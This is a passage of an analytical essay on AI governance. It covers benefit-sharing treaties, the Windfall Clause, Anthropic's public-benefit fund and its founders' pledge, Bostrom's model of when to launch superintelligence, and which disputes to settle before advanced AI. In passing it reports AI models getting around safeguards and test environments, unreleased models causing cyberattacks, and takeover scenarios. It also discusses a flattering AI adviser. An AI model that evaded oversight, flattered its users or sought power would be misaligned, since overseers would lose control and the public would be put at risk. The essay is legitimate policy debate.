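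Inspectors can tell the rival whether the leader has trained a forbidden model or hidden income, but they cannot force a superpower to share its gains. Mutual distrust over inspection and the order of concessions helped defeat the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. AI adds the possibility of lock-in, where the winner's advantage becomes permanent and the loser can no longer retaliate.

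An agreement to share the gains can therefore be enforced only if the winner still needs something from the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A country that made an irreplaceable component could then stop supplying it if the leader broke its word. This works only until the leader can make the component itself, which superintelligence might let it do much sooner. Handing over part of the gains before the race ends would be safer, for example by exchanging shares in companies or giving several governments joint control of the most powerful systems.

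AI might also make promises easier to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if other countries could check that a system follows a published specification of its behaviour, they would know much better how threatening it was. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes AI agents that could carry out commitments with complicated conditions, which ordinary contracts handle badly. A government can use such agents to bind itself to pay, but it can also use them for extortion by binding itself to attack, and nobody may be able to stop them in a crisis.

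MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making these commitments credible is "very challenging" and hope that AI will help. But AI good enough to enforce a treaty between superpowers may arrive only after it is clear who will win, when the leader has much less to gain from signing.

### Sharing between countries

Governments outside the race may have more to offer than the girl in the village. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that leading states may want help with export controls, data security and safety standards. They could share benefits in return for that help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats shared benefits as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI. It also describes a scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with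 uncertified ones. A country that left the treaty would lose its access to the market, which gives members some reason to stay.

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a leading state could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled staff; access to finished systems; and money from company profits or tax revenue. Sharing computing power does the most for a recipient's independence, because the recipient can then build its own systems, but it may also help create new competitors or spread dangerous capabilities. Money is safer to share but leaves the recipient dependent on further payments.

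Because of that dependence, a powerful state could use the benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its interests, which Dennis and colleagues call coercion. A safety treaty would also depend on the threat to withhold benefits, which some governments would see as enforcement and others as blackmail. The researchers also consider whether markets will spread AI anyway, making sharing unnecessary. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries, but access to them doesn't include a share of the profits, and people without reliable internet or a computer get neither.

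They recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as digital infrastructure in poorer countries, while governments negotiate over the rest. None of these options obliges a state to share anything.

### A contract for enormous profits

Companies have one advantage over states because courts can enforce their contracts. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a contract in which an AI company would promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits for the benefit of humanity. The company would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. As with an income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket.

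O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this bracket | Owed on $5 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. Because every rate is below 100 percent, the company would always gain by earning more.

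This would have looked cheap to a company signing in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits, the same payment every year afterwards, and a discount rate of about 10 percent. They estimate the expected cost at $649 million in present value, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. With a discount rate of exactly 10 percent, the cost would be about $1.1 billion, but both figures are tiny compared with the eventual payment.

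The low expected cost also matters in law, because American courts give directors wide discretion over corporate donations and judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year the company was valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that does not make the original grant excessive. The comparison also suggests that a board should adopt the clause before vast profits become likely. After that, it would be giving away far more in expectation, and its shareholders would have a better case against it.

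One objection is that governments should tax these profits instead and let voters decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that persuading one company is easier than winning a majority for major tax reform, and that a contract can direct money across borders. They also worry about creative accounting and refusal to pay. The clause would bind a company that signed it, but as a published proposal it has no legal force.

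OpenAI tried something related by capping its early investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. A $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. According to the newsletter Market Memo, the company dropped this structure in October 2025 because it was too complicated for ordinary capital markets. The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and the company dropped it once that looked more likely. A legal commitment offers little protection if it is easy to change. Fried, an expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, would not be surprised if OpenAI also asked state attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement that came with its new structure if that agreement hindered a stock-market listing.

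### Anthropic's shares and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would start with 5 percent of the company and might make direct payments to particular groups, including workers harmed by AI. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. This goes beyond a statement of intent, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic had given no timetable for distributing the money.

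The board may, but does not have to, add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. The wording does not make clear whether each 50 percent is measured from the previous step or from the original baseline. If the company became ten times as valuable, the fund could reach 15 percent of the company under the first reading and 41 percent under the second. Anthropic has promised more detail on these milestones.

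Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its October estimate on the latest private share price. At the price of the November public offering, the pledge was worth $112 billion. According to the company's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and they are not legally binding. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

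The pledge would also do little to spread power. The founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and each can keep a say in how to cast them while holding only 2 percent of their original stock. A separate trust limits the founders because it can appoint most of the board, but they could still give away nearly all their wealth and keep most of their influence over the company.

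The founders' pledge also differs from the exchange that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind, because the founders asked for nothing in return and no rival agreed to slow down or share its own gains. If another company wins the race, the pledge may be worth very little.

### Taxes and public ownership

Taxes can share the gains without depending on anyone's generosity. In the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns of an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" and proposes that governments begin by measuring job losses more carefully. They could then offer wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would consider investment accounts for everyone, or a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher tax on capital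 gains.

These proposals bind neither Anthropic nor any government. Their order makes sense for someone who is unsure how many jobs AI will destroy. It is riskier for someone who worries about bargaining power, because the largest transfer comes last, when the companies that would pay for it may be much stronger. A legislature could reduce that risk by passing the tax now, to take effect only if wages fell below a set share of national income, although a later legislature could still repeal it.

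Public ownership would come closer to a real bargain made before anyone knows who will win. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for a public wealth fund that would take a stake in AI companies. If the fund held shares in every leading developer, it would gain no matter which one won, and nobody would have to persuade the winner to share afterwards. But it would have to buy or receive the shares before the result was clear, and an American fund would do nothing for people in other countries unless Americans chose to include them.

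## What does waiting cost?

Governments take years to negotiate treaties and pass tax laws, and about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, every year spent on politics first would mean a great many preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a wait could be justified despite those deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe.

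### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

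(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. At a risk of 97 percent, people would have a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, or 42 years on average. The result depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent.

Many people who want to wait don't want to wait for ever, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. In this model, people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch. Meanwhile researchers make AI safer, and the probability of disaster falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to launch comes when a little more safety work would gain no more expected years of life than ordinary deaths would cost. The best wait, in years, is

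t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of disaster today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the expression comes to 1.07, so the best wait is about eight months.

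| Risk of disaster today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

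The best wait is usually zero when safety work makes little difference, and short when the work goes very fast. It also depends on other assumptions. In the eight-month case, it rises to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. It falls to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, then rises to 1.1 years if people are also cautious about gambling with their lives.

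### What a year of politics would have to achieve

Bostrom's model contains no politics, but the arithmetic is the same whether safer technology or better politics lowers the risk. This example uses his assumptions but isn't in his paper. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, an immediate launch gives each person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life on average. If everyone waits a year, one person in 40 dies, so waiting raises that average only if it cuts the risk to below about 18 percent. A five-year wait has to cut the risk to just under 10 percent. A wait of more than about nine years can't raise the average even if it removes the risk entirely.

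An agreement that dealt only with political dangers would have to remove a larger share of them to justify the delay. Suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points come from technical failure and 5 from something like a permanent tyranny, which for simplicity counts as equally bad. A year of negotiation that did nothing about the technical part would then have to remove two-fifths of the political danger.

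However, these figures exaggerate the cost of a short delay. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's eight billion people. Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean 200 million. He chose that rate to match the average remaining lifetime, but deaths are concentrated among the old, and most people alive today will not die for decades. With the actual number of deaths, a year's wait would be justified if it cut the risk from 20 percent to about 19.5 percent.

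The best waits also change. At a constant death rate of 0.8 percent, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the right wait is closer to a decade than to eight months. Bostrom is still right that delay leads to deaths and that a long enough delay is a mistake. But his model gives much less reason to object to a delay of a year or two than his tables suggest.

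### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they could launch superintelligence and then being ready to pause before they do. He expects safety researchers to learn the most once they can test the real system, perhaps with its help.

He assumes that once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until the system arrives, the best pause once it is built is about nine months. If developers could also speed up the work as much as they liked, they would do best to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

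The advice depends on those rates, which are guesses. If researchers could learn nearly as much from weaker systems, they would have less reason to hurry to build the dangerous one.

Bostrom's model also puts all the risk of an AI disaster at launch, but AI models can cause harm before they are released. MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, AI companies' experiments with unreleased models led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. These attacks were far less severe than human extinction.

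A late pause may suit engineers, but it is a bad time to start political negotiations over who gets what, because everyone can already see who is ahead. Rivals would do better to agree in advance on the terms of the pause, including how long it lasts, who may inspect the system and what the other parties receive if it works.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, at least if they think only of themselves. An 85-year-old will probably die during a ten-year delay, while a 20-year-old will almost certainly survive it and then face a lower risk at launch. Poor people have less to lose and more to gain. Populations in poor countries are younger, but not by enough to offset their shorter life expectancy. A policy that gives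 extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier date.

One might answer that people who reach 70 have had a full life and that the young should come first. Bostrom suspects that this view appeals because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he hopes superintelligence would end. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

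The launch date is therefore also a dispute over who gains and who loses, and the people with the most influence over it are seldom very old or very sick. Bostrom worries that these influential people might postpone the launch again and again. At present, a launch that comes too early seems the greater danger, since the executives who set the pace may want profit or glory. Individuals' preferences also don't depend only on self-interest. A grandmother might prefer a later and safer launch for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers.

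All this assumes that the poor would get the medicine. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who would benefit, and a commenter on it asks why everyone should expect a longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got one, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. If 1 percent of people could expect to live another 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average remaining life expectancy would be 53.6 years, and the rule Bostrom starts with would still favour a launch with a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. The other 99 percent would run that risk for no benefit. Anyone who wants to hurry for the sake of the sick and the poor therefore has a reason to settle access to the treatments first.

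### People the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive now, and mostly considers only how long and how well they live. When critics objected online, he replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more complicated one.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that readers will take from his paper anyway. He has a point, since Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but also offers a slogan that a hurried policymaker could easily remember. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

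Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly objected that patients normally decide about their own operations, whereas in Bostrom's paper a planner seems to decide for everybody. Bostrom answered that one can study the trade-offs without saying who should make the choice. But developers are already making it. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to decide this.

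Slight concern for future people changes the results considerably. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. The best wait in the eight-month case became eleven years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

The same commenter noticed that Bostrom lets his probability of disaster also represent the share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children.

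Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people differs from letting a technology go ahead. The commenter answered that the same comparison applies to the lower risks in the later models. It does, but by the same reasoning, much surgery would be unacceptable. A patient may accept a 5 percent chance of dying in an operation, but a hospital may not kill one patient in twenty to cure the rest. The difference is largely consent, so the example supports Häggström's complaint more than it shows that any particular risk is too high.

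Bostrom reached a very different result in 2003, when he asked what would produce the greatest number of worthwhile lives over the whole future. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could last one billion, reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1 percent of that time. The difference is not simply a change of mind, because he wrote in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed.

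For someone who takes the longer view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation first. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 20 percent to 19.9 percent. Even on this view, a delay has no value unless it makes people safer.

### How a pause can go wrong

A pause can also do harm, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways it might. If governments pause too early, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where the public sees less of it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause, or never end it.

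One critic replied that many items on the list describe a failed pause, so they are not arguments against a pause that works. That is fair for secret projects and badly written rules, but not for surveillance or a permanent ban, because those dangers grow when governments enforce the pause well. Most of the list also doesn't apply if people negotiate while development continues, as several of the more modest proposals for prior settlement would allow.

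Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is too short for most political processes. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* estimates that a proper global deliberation would need a few years, and adds that "we may not have that much time". A longer pause would require rivals to wait too.

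### Rivals who might not wait

Even if the world would gain from waiting, a country or company that waits alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists among the usual objections that coordinating anything with the whole world seems "wildly tricky". Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Whenever someone proposes binding rules, they write, the companies and their government answer that China would win.

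Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, and chases the hare only for fear that someone else will. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough for safety and the hare is a temporary lead. Many people instead assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

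Landemore and Tang give no numbers, but these fit their description. Each cell lists the value to country A first, then the value to country B.

| | B waits | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best to make the same choice as B. If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by waiting and 2 by racing. If p is the probability that B will wait, A's expected value is 4p from waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so A should wait when p is above two-thirds.

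Coordinating a slowdown is harder with more developers. If there were six, and any one of them could spoil the slowdown, each would have to be about 92 percent sure that each of the other five would slow down too.

On this account the rivals need assurance more than coercion, which makes the argument attractive, but promises alone do not provide assurance. In the table, a country that intends to race gets 3 if its rival waits and only 2 if its rival races. A company that planned to race would likewise want everyone else to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but a company that planned to race might say the same things in public.

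Landemore and Tang ask for verification and for a witness whom all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival government, because the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. The citizens' assembly they propose could act as a witness and give a finding legitimacy, but it would need technical inspectors to detect a hidden training run.

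Even perfect inspection helps only if the race is a stag hunt, and that depends on how much a country would gain by leading alone. If that gain were 3.5 instead of the 3 in the table, A would need to be 80 percent sure that B would wait. At 4 or above, no amount of trust would give A a selfish reason to wait, and above 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expected its lead to become permanent, and wanted that, might well value it at more than 4. So the prospect of lock-in, which makes early agreement seem important, also makes it harder to reach.

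Beliefs about danger matter just as much. Landemore and Tang rank a lone lead below a shared slowdown partly because racing might ruin the leader too. Suppose that leading alone is worth 5 without a disaster and 0 with one. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 30 percent values the lead at 3.5 and prefers the slowdown. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent values the lead at 4.5 and races, even if inspectors can prove that everyone else has stopped. Changing its decision would take either evidence that the risk is higher or an enforceable agreement to share the gains, which would make leading alone less valuable.

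Bostrom suggests a more limited arrangement for a close race between the United States and China. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. The pause would not cover improvements in algorithms, but neither side would have to trust the other for long.

### Does politics improve with time?

Even if everyone waited, the delay would help only if people used it well. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, hopes that slowing the release of unsafe models would give regulation time to catch up. So far, regulation has not reliably caught up. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and adds that in each case one side was organised and the public was not. Three examples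 picked to make a point don't establish a trend, but they do suggest that a delay could help the side that is already better at lobbying.

The online discussion of Bostrom's paper was partly about the same question. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the discussion, expects that without advanced AI people would develop safer technologies that made humanity much better at governing itself. Another participant thought a pause was feasible but doubted that it would put competent people in charge in most of the places that matter. Neither offered much evidence, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement. Tomasik's case for delay works only if something like Habryka's prediction is right.

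A 2022 essay, *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, raises the possibility that better government could make things worse for a while. More skilled immigration, cheaper housing near technology companies and abundant energy are sensible policies, but they might speed up AI more than they speed up safety research. The essay acknowledges that a society sensible enough to adopt them might also handle AI sensibly. Its argument is about policies for growth, and it gives no reason to think that better courts or a better way of negotiating with China would increase the danger.

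The politics of AI changed quickly in 2026, but not because anyone had waited. Landemore and Tang note that the executives' statements in September came after months in which AI models had begun to get around safeguards and test environments. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Experience with real systems seems to have changed people's minds more than years of warnings did. That is a reason to develop AI slowly enough to learn from it, rather than stop early and hope that attitudes will mature by themselves.

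The value of a delay also depends on its purpose. A year for the United States and China to arrange inspections of each other's data centres would have a natural end, whereas nobody can say when politics in general will have improved enough. If both sides kept to the arrangement and the risk of disaster fell from 20 percent to 19, the year would be worthwhile at the actual death rate, even to someone who cared only about people alive today.

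## Which disputes can be left until after advanced AI exists?

If people could leave most political disputes until advanced AI exists and can help settle them, putting politics first would take much less time, and fewer people would die during the wait. The case for deferral is that only alignment would have to come first. A misaligned superintelligence would take control, and agreements about taxes or space law would no longer matter. An aligned one could help people settle the same disputes, probably better than they can today.

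### Alignment before everything else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, made a version of this argument in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He compared arguing about an AI's goals, before anyone knew how to give it goals, to "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution". An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, whatever its designers had wanted. When people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he replied that the solar system would fill with tiny copies of the Qur'an instead, which would be just as fatal. He thought well-meaning university researchers with venture capital were far more likely to build such an AI first.

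Karnofsky makes a milder version of the point in his Cold Takes essay. He thinks it matters enormously which country or coalition leads in AI, but fears that people overrate this compared with misalignment, because they find helping the good guys beat the bad guys more exciting than preventing an accident that would ruin everybody, and because they are too sure who the good guys are. If nobody can control an AI, a fight over who controls it is pointless. The fight may also make the accident more likely, because both sides will have less time for safety.

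That is a good reason not to race for an unsafe AI, but a much weaker reason to let other disputes wait. Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 40 percent should discount the value of a political guarantee by 40 percent, since it would still matter in the other 60 percent of cases. Work on one problem also doesn't have to delay work on the other. The diplomats who could negotiate over armed drones would not otherwise be solving alignment. Yudkowsky worried that arguing about goals was "easy, fun, and distracting", which was a serious concern in 2004, when hardly anyone worked on the technical problem. But he also thought that a project could solve that problem and still fail by choosing a bad goal, just as most successful revolutions, in his view, go on to "wreak havoc".

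### A goal that nobody has to fight over

Yudkowsky's own proposal for the AI's goal deferred the dispute over values. He wanted the AI to act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's extrapolated volition is to have box B. The AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone, on moral questions as well as factual ones, and would act where the corrected wishes agreed. It would also consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, so 10 percent of people with a strong and clear preference might outweigh 60 percent with a weak and confused one.

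Yudkowsky meant all this only as a starting point, which he called the initial dynamic. If people's extrapolated wishes were for a constitution, a different AI or no AI, the system would replace itself or shut down.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over that starting point. He returned to the al-Qaeda programmers, now supposing they had mastered the technical problems and feared their own mistakes. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. The best advice he might accept is to look beyond his present beliefs and to include the whole world, so they should follow that advice too. The exercise works rather like a veil of ignorance. Yudkowsky says he would delete an adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so that nobody could ask to be given the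 world.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, adds that people can agree on a method while disagreeing about the answer. Two honest scientists who dispute the mass of an electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it, especially before the experiment has produced a result.

But people would have to agree on the method, and they might well fight over whose wishes should count. The proposal on Arbital would give equal weight to everyone now alive. A commenter there imagines a rich woman who wants weight to depend on present influence, an old-fashioned man who wants to include the dead, and a mother of many children who wants to include future generations. The commenter also notes that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost all researchers, investors and regulators, the people best placed to obstruct the plan.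 Giving each party enough influence that it had no reason to break away might be a more natural way to prevent conflict, but it would leave very little for people who have no power now.

Other details of the method matter just as much. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to the Arbital page, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the future is settled by bargaining based on people's extrapolated wishes, and a lottery makes one person dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose also that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. If the best future is worth 1 to everyone else, the hell is worth −100, so the lottery is worth at most 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them. Since that is worse than nothing, the 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

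Arbital also suggests a safeguard in case most people turn out to have monstrous wishes, for example if 90 percent would happily own artificial slaves. The extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could then veto the result. The safeguard is understandable, but it gives everyone else a reason to fight for a place among the contributors, which is the kind of conflict that Yudkowsky in 2004 wanted to avoid.

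According to Arbital, an AI that acts on humanity's wishes is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI, so a project should first build a system for some limited task that removes the immediate danger. The essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends much the same order. Someone stabilises the situation and then passes the question of values to a healthy process, without locking in the morals of any company, government or nation. But whoever stabilises the situation will then have enormous power. Arbital therefore recommends that people agree now on what later developers will do, and set up checks that hold them to it. Even this plan for deferring the dispute over values requires people to settle the procedure first.

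The developers may not keep to it. One participant in the online discussion *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* argues that people who run AGI projects like power, and that anyone who doesn't like it enough will soon lose it to someone who does. Such people would want an AI that followed their own instructions. The participant thinks this would also be safer than trying to build in everyone's values, so they could cite safety as a respectable excuse.

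### When deferral fails

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept putting off work that later AI will do so much better that early efforts hardly count. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand is useful only until then. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to study it now. But they describe several circumstances in which a dispute can't wait.

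A dispute may arise before the AI that could help resolve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence would then be no help in restoring the balance of power, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise earlier than the danger of a takeover by AI systems alone, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have power.

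The best chance to settle a dispute may come long before the dispute itself. Rules for new areas can last a long time. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by about 2027. Even with superintelligence, people might not negotiate treaties and new institutions much faster. Elections and changes of chief executive also take time, so choices made years earlier may determine who is in charge when superintelligence arrives. Rivals lose their reason to share once they know who has won. Computer scientists could refuse as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their research.

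Deferral also fails if whoever controls the AI has no reason to reopen the dispute. Perhaps only the heads of AI companies or a few influential people in one country will have access to superintelligence. Leaders with access may still ignore advice they dislike. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and that a flattering AI would be no better. They want early work on widening access and on standards for how AI advisers should behave, including whether an AI adviser should refuse to help a politician pursue narrow self-interest.

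The table applies these tests to six disputes. The entries are judgements, and most of them split a dispute into a part that should be settled early and a part that can wait.

| Dispute | Does it arise before AI can help? | Does the chance to settle it close early? | Would those in control reopen it? | Settle early | Leave until later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income from automation | Probably, if wages fall first | Yes, as workers lose bargaining power | Elected governments might; owners of AI have little reason | A guaranteed minimum share | Tax rates and the size of payments |
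| Command of automated armed forces | Yes | Yes, once the forces exist | No | Who can give orders and who can block them | Some technical standards |
| Limits on any one group's power | Yes | Yes, once the likely winner is known | No | Binding limits and wide access to AI | Details of new institutions |
| Ownership of space resources | Probably not | Possibly, if early rules or claims last | The first claimant has little reason | A bar on permanent claims | How to divide the resources |
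| Moral status of AI systems | Possibly | Yes, if businesses come to depend on systems without rights | Owners have little reason | Basic protections and rules on copying and voting | Which systems are conscious and what full rights they have |
| Which values guide AI | Yes | Possibly, if later systems inherit early choices | Only if they accept that they may be wrong | Conduct in a crisis and who can change the goals | Humanity's ultimate values |

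Who commands automated forces is the clearest example of a dispute that should not be left until after advanced AI exists. A commander who already had a loyal army of machines would have no need to accept a superintelligence's plan for sharing command. Countries are already working out norms and laws for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones they build later.

Disputes over income are less urgent, since a later government can change tax rates as long as elections and courts survive. Limits on power are therefore more urgent than most other disputes, because people who keep those limits can return to the others later.

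The moral status of AI systems is harder to judge, since nobody knows whether or when they will be conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse think regulation should not depend on consensus about this, because consensus is unlikely. They suggest some minimal rules instead. The law might require that a sentient AI system be able to state its interests truthfully and refuse a task for a good reason, and it could forbid anyone to simulate a living person without consent. An owner could reload an AI system from a saved copy, so a right to leave would also have to prevent the owner from reloading a copy that had objected. But MacAskill and Moorhouse don't want AI systems to have as many rights as possible, because some rights could help the systems take power.

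Voting rights could suddenly become an urgent question. Karnofsky asks in Cold Takes what would happen if someone could copy an AI system billions of times and each copy had a vote. Whoever could pay for the most computers might win every election, and could also design the voters to support a particular party. A country that gave AI systems the vote before deciding how to treat copies might not be able to take it back, because the copies could vote against the change.

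AI companies are already making decisions about values. In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a handful of companies currently determine how AI systems use their growing discretion. Even at the leading companies, only a few people shape the models' character. Some of their choices can't wait for a wiser AI. For example, if a president gives an AI system an order that may violate the US Constitution, the system needs some rule for how sure it must be of the violation before it refuses. Whether it refuses might help decide who controls the next system.

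### Agreeing to postpone an irreversible step

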